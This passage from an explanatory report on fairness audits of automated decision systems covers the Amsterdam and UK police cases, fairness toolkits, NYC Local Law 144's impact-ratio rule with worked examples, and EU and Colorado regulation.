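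The rates for Black and white people differ by about 5.5 points, which would satisfy a 10-point tolerance, but the rate for Black people is more than 100 times the rate for white people, so the choice between a difference and a ratio matters a great deal here. The figure for all Black people also averages over a 25-fold difference between men and women.

The Guardian reported in December 2025 that police leaders had known of the bias since a 2024 review. They raised the threshold to reduce it, which cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. They reversed the decision a month later after forces complained of losing leads. The Home Office said it had bought a new algorithm and would test it in 2026.

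### Finding the cause of a gap

If a laboratory runs the same photographs through the same software at two thresholds, any change in the gap must come from the threshold. In Amsterdam, the model changed between the first test and the pilot, and so did the applicants and the conditions under which staff judged them. Any of these changes could have caused the reversal.

Running both versions of Smart Check on the pilot applications would have helped explain why the reweighted model wrongly flagged more Dutch than non-Dutch applicants. If the original model did the same, reweighting could not be the main cause. If the original model still wrongly flagged more non-Dutch applicants, reweighting had probably overcorrected. The city gave Lighthouse Reports results covering both versions of the model and three sets of data, but the published methodology doesn't include this comparison.

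Testing for other causes requires a different study design. To detect a change in the labels, the city could have asked the same assessors to judge a mix of old and new applications without knowing the scores. To learn whether the model was fairer than the caseworkers, it could have assigned applications at random to one or the other, then had assessors judge all the flagged cases without knowing which had flagged them.

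An investigation of one deployment, however thorough, can't show how often classifiers become unfair after launch. Amsterdam opened its records while it was confident that it had built a fair model, and Meta reported its results under a court settlement. The evidence leaves out operators who never measured the gap or who kept the result private.

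## How organisations audit: surveys, compliance studies and legal rules

Companies rarely publish their fairness audits, so researchers have learned about ordinary practice mainly by interviewing the people who build the models. Another source is the audit results that New York City's hiring law requires some employers to publish.

### What practitioners say they do and lack

Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners and surveyed 267 for *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2019). Academic work at the time concentrated on training methods, while the practitioners more often tried to fix unfairness by changing their data. Many teams did not know which group each person belonged to, although most audit methods require this information. Some had only coarse information, such as the make-up of a neighbourhood.

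Newer interviews suggest that many obstacles remain. *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (2025) reports on interviews with 22 people working on AI projects. The interviewees found fairness definitions hard to interpret and apply, had trouble choosing a measure, and lacked time, good data and suitable tools. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025) reports on interviews with 26 practitioners across 23 countries. Fairness competed with other priorities in their work, such as finishing the software's functions and meeting deadlines.

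Interviews like these can identify obstacles but can't show how common they are. If 11 of 22 people mentioned deadlines, the 95% confidence interval for the share among all practitioners would run from about 29% to 71%, even if the 22 were a random sample. People who agree to talk about fairness probably also care about it more than their colleagues do.

### What the toolkits calculate

Free tools have existed for years, which may make the complaint about tools seem odd. The best known are Fairlearn (which began at Microsoft), AI Fairness 360 (from IBM) and Aequitas (from the University of Chicago). All three calculate rates for each group from a table of decisions, true outcomes and groups, but they summarise those rates differently, as the loan example with one threshold shows.

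| Toolkit | Measure | Result for the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Fairlearn | Difference in approval rates | 0.18 |
| Fairlearn | Larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates | 0.125 |
| AI Fairness 360 | Average of the two gaps, keeping their signs | −0.0625 |
| Aequitas | Ratio of approval rates | 0.67 |
| Aequitas | Ratio of false positive rates | 0.44 |

AI Fairness 360 includes a signed average of the group differences in true and false positive rates, which can be zero even when a classifier violates equalized odds. If group B's true positive rate is 10 percentage points lower than group A's and its false positive rate is 10 percentage points higher, the two differences cancel, although the classifier is less accurate for group B in both respects. The toolkit also offers a version that averages the absolute differences, which avoids this problem.

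None of the three tools reports uncertainty by default. Fairlearn can calculate bootstrap intervals and Aequitas can test for statistical significance, but the user has to turn these options on. The standard measures in AI Fairness 360 are single numbers. In the loan example, the gap of 12.5 points in false positive rates has a 95% interval from about −2.5 to 27.5 points, so a developer who sees only "0.125" could easily mistake a weak result for a clear one.

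### New York City's bias audit

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that employers use to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. An independent auditor must test the software for disparate impact by sex, race and ethnicity. The city began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines the main calculation:

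impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most selected group

The auditor calculates this ratio for the sexes, for seven racial and ethnic categories, and for the 14 combinations of the two. The four-fifths rule uses the same calculation but adds a threshold of 80%. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), by the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, explains that the law sets no threshold and doesn't require an employer to act on a bad result. An employer therefore can't fail a bias audit, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

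To calculate the ratio, an auditor needs only each person's group and whether they were selected. This makes the audit feasible, since an employer never learns how the people it rejected would have performed. But the ratio can't detect unequal error rates. Suppose 100 people from each group apply for a job, and 50 in each group are qualified.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified people selected | 40 | 25 |
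| Unqualified people selected | 10 | 25 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 50% |

The impact ratio is a perfect 1.00, yet a qualified person in group B has a much smaller chance than one in group A.

Some tools give each applicant a score instead of a yes or no. The auditor then compares the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample, whatever cutoff the employer uses. For example, an employer might have 100 applicants from each of two groups, with half of each group scoring above the median. If it interviews only the top 20 applicants, 16 from group A and four from group B, the official ratio is 1.00, but the ratio of interview rates is 0.25.

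The rule has a different weakness for tools that select people, because it counts who moves forward in hiring, which may depend on recruiters as well as the software. If recruiters often advance applicants whom the tool ranks too low, the ratio will make the tool look fairer than it is.

### Which data the auditor may use

The auditor must normally use historical data from real use of the tool. This is a strength of the law, because the people in the audit are similar to those the tool will be used on next. But employers may pool their data, even if they hire for different jobs. An employer may rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool.

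Pooling data from several employers can hide a problem at one of them. Suppose a large employer selects half of its 4,500 male applicants and half of its 4,500 female applicants. A small employer selects half of its 500 men but only a quarter of its 500 women, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.50. The pooled ratio is 0.95, which both employers can publish.

If historical records are too few for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data, such as invented applications. The department has set no standard for statistical significance and no requirements for test data, though the published summary must explain where the data came from. The auditor may also limit historical data to one region or period, and should explain why.

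Auditors may not infer anyone's race or sex. This rule avoids the distortions of guessing people's groups from surnames and addresses, but it leaves out everyone who declined to answer. The summary must state how many people were left out. In one of the department's examples, the tool assessed 250 people of unknown sex or race, about 9% of the total.

An audit expires one year after its date, whether or not the vendor has changed the model since.

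### Small groups in the city's examples

The rule does not require confidence intervals, but one of the department's examples shows why they matter. In that example, the tool selected 52.2% of White men, the highest rate for any combination of race and sex. The table compares two other groups with White men, using confidence intervals calculated from the department's figures.

| Group | Selected | Impact ratio | Gap, points | 95% interval, points |
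|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 95 of 226 | 0.81 | 10.1 | 2.1 to 18.2 |
| Native American or Alaska Native women | 7 of 17 | 0.79 | 11.0 | −12.9 to 34.9 |

The gap for Black men is large enough to need an explanation, at least before any correction for testing many groups, whereas selecting one more of the 17 women would have raised their ratio to 0.90. An employer that applied the 80% mark mechanically would instead worry about the women's ratio and ignore the gap for Black men.

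The auditor may leave a group out of the ratio calculations if it makes up less than 2% of the data. The summary must still give the reason, the number of people and their selection rate. In this example the 17 women are 0.7% of the sample, so the auditor could leave the only ratio below 0.80 out of the table of combinations.

A percentage is the wrong basis for such an exclusion, because a ratio's precision depends on the number of people in the group. In an audit of a million applicants, the auditor could leave out a group of 19,000. In the department's second example, which covers 168 applicants, the auditor has to calculate a ratio for just four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men, because they make up 2.4% of the data.

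A tiny group with the highest rate also affects every other group's ratio, because its rate is the denominator. Three of those four men scored above the median, a rate of 75%. If the fourth had too, their rate would have been 100%, and the ratio for Asian women would have fallen from 0.33 to 0.25 without any change in how the tool treated them. With 14 groups of four to 20 people, even a tool that treated every group identically would almost certainly give at least one ratio below 0.80.

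The law does help outsiders in one way, by requiring employers to publish the number of applicants in each group as well as the rates. Readers can then calculate the missing intervals and catch mistakes, such as one in the department's own first example. Its table by race lists 408 Hispanic or Latino applicants, of whom 204 were selected, while its table of combinations adds up to 395 applicants and 172 selections. The first table therefore has 13 more applicants but 32 more selections, which is impossible. With the second set of figures, the group's impact ratio would be 0.84 instead of 0.97.

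Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) collected and analysed audits conducted under the law, and they raise several of these issues in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*. They list data requirements, data reliability, demographic inclusiveness and the impact ratio itself among the problems that other cities should address. Both work for Eticas, which built software for complying with the law, so they have a commercial interest in how such rules develop, but they have also seen more of these audits than most critics.

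### How many employers complied

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers for the documents that the law requires. Only 18 employers (4.6%) had posted an audit, and 13 (3.3%) had posted a notice telling applicants about the tool.

These numbers don't show that the other employers broke the law, because the law applies only if the tool's output is the sole factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrules other conclusions. An employer can decide that its recruiters will give the score no more weight than the interview, and then it doesn't have to publish anything. Outsiders can't tell whether an employer that publishes nothing has done this, is breaking the law, or doesn't use such a tool. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance".

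Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.80. The tools may really have selected the groups at similar rates, but employers with worse results had a reason to stop using the tool or to conclude that the law didn't cover it. We therefore can't infer from the published ratios what is typical of hiring software in the city.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined how the city enforced Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. In a December 2025 report, the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, whereas the city's department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The department agreed to most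 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

According to the Comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. Enforcement also relies partly on complaints, and applicants are unlikely to complain about a tool they don't know about. The 17 instances concern compliance with the law's procedures, not whether the classifiers were fair. An employer could follow every procedure and still use a tool with a large fairness gap.

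### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act puts its main duties about bias on the providers of "high-risk" systems, including those used in hiring and credit. In the European Commission's current official text, *Article 10* requires providers to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also have appropriate statistical properties for the groups of people on whom the provider intends the system to be used.

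These duties do not yet apply because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to the National Law Review, the start date for hiring, credit and other stand-alone systems moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For systems built into regulated products, it is now 2 August 2028. A system on the market before the relevant date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

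Article 10 covers data quality, which doesn't guarantee a fair classifier on its own, and it sets no fairness criterion, tolerance or minimum sample size.

The 2026 regulation also changed the rule on sensitive data. European law restricts the use of data on characteristics such as ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, which makes it hard to measure a gap between ethnic groups. The original Act had an exception for providers of high-risk systems. A new Article 4a, already in force, replaces it with one that also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and providers and users of other AI systems. It permits these additional organisations to look for bias but doesn't oblige them to. Sex and age are not among the sensitive categories, so an auditor can compare men with women without this exception, subject to ordinary data protection law.

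Three of the conditions in Article 4a affect how an audit can work:

- The organisation may use sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective. Synthetic records can't reveal an unknown fairness gap in real decisions, so an auditor should usually be able to justify using real ones.
- Other parties may not receive or access the data. Read literally, this makes it difficult to hand individual records to an outside auditor.
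- The organisation must delete the data once it has corrected the bias, or at the end of the retention period if that comes first. A later audit may therefore need new records, which would be better evidence about current applicants anyway but cost more to collect.

### Colorado's new law

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026. The new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), and the requirement to conduct impact assessments, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026).

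The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about jobs, loans, housing, insurance and several other services. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted that a pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the law.

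A bank that uses such a tool will have to tell applicants that it does. If it refuses someone, it must describe the tool's role within 30 days. On request, it must explain how to correct wrong personal data and offer a human review where commercially reasonable. These rights may help a person whose file contains a mistake, but they can't reveal a fairness gap, because each applicant sees only their own decision.

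The law doesn't require anyone to test for bias. For at least three years, companies must keep the records needed to show that they complied. These may include the version of the tool and a log of changes, which would help an auditor identify the model that made a decision. The records don't have to include applicants' groups or whether borrowers repaid, so a company could keep every required record and still be unable to calculate an approval gap.

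Colorado relies instead on its existing discrimination laws. The developer and the user of a tool can each be liable in proportion to their fault, and a contract can't shift that liability from one to the other. This gives companies some reason to audit voluntarily. Illinois also prohibits the discriminatory use of AI in employment, under amendments that took effect in January 2026 (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026).

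### The rules compared with a sound audit

None of the three laws requires everything that an auditor needs to show that a classifier meets a fairness criterion.

| What a sound audit needs | New York City | EU, Article 10 | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stated measure of the gap | Ratio of selection or scoring rates | None specified | None |
| A tolerance | None | None | None |
| True outcomes, for error rates | Not required | Not specified | Not required |
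| People's groups | Required, but not inferred | Sensitive data allowed under conditions | Not required |
| Enough people in each group | No minimum | "Appropriate statistical properties" | No rule |
| A confidence interval | Not required | Not specified | Not required |
| Application date for hiring tools | Enforced since July 2023 | December 2027 | January 2027 |

New York's rule comes closest to requiring a fairness test, because it requires a count of decisions by group. An employer could make its bias audit a useful test of demographic parity by choosing a tolerance in advance and publishing uncertainty intervals. To test equal opportunity, it would also need outcomes for some of the people it rejected.

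Requiring every employer to prove compliance would be a mistaken way to fix these gaps, because most will never have enough applicants from each group to do so. Pooling their data would help, as long as the auditor also checked whether the ratio differs between employers.

### Who does the audit

A company's own staff have the best access, so they can test old versions of a model, track outcomes and run an experiment, as Amsterdam did with its pilot. But they answer to the managers who want the product released, and the company can keep an unwelcome result private. In the EU, companies will normally still assess their own hiring and credit tools, because the EU plans outside certification only for biometric systems among the stand-alone high-risk ones.

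A hired auditor has less reason to protect the product but usually sees only what the client provides. New York City bars auditors who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, or who have a financial interest in the vendor or the employer. But the client can still choose and pay the auditor, and the city keeps no list of approved auditors. Vendors may commission the audit and coordinate the data collection themselves. Since every tool needs a new audit each year, an auditor who reports bad ratios risks losing repeat business.

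The city's rules also leave a lot to the auditor's judgment. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules don't specify how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. An auditor who wants to keep a client can make the lenient choice on each of these points without breaking a rule.

Regulators, journalists and academics don't depend on the company for income, but they often can't get its records. Journalists may have an incentive to emphasise a gap, because a fair system makes a weaker story. Independence doesn't guarantee a thorough check. The Comptroller and the city's department are both public bodies, and they reached very different counts for the same 32 companies.

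European equality bodies will be able to request the documentation that companies prepare under the AI Act. The documents would show which tests a company ran, but wouldn't by themselves let the equality bodies run a test that the company had avoided. An organisation may also show auditors a different model from the one it uses.

In Amsterdam, city staff ran tests that Lighthouse Reports had written, which suggests a workable compromise. A regulator could strengthen this arrangement by choosing the auditor, setting the fee and requiring the company to record every decision and the model version that made it. The auditor could then recalculate a random sample of those decisions and investigate any that didn't match the record.
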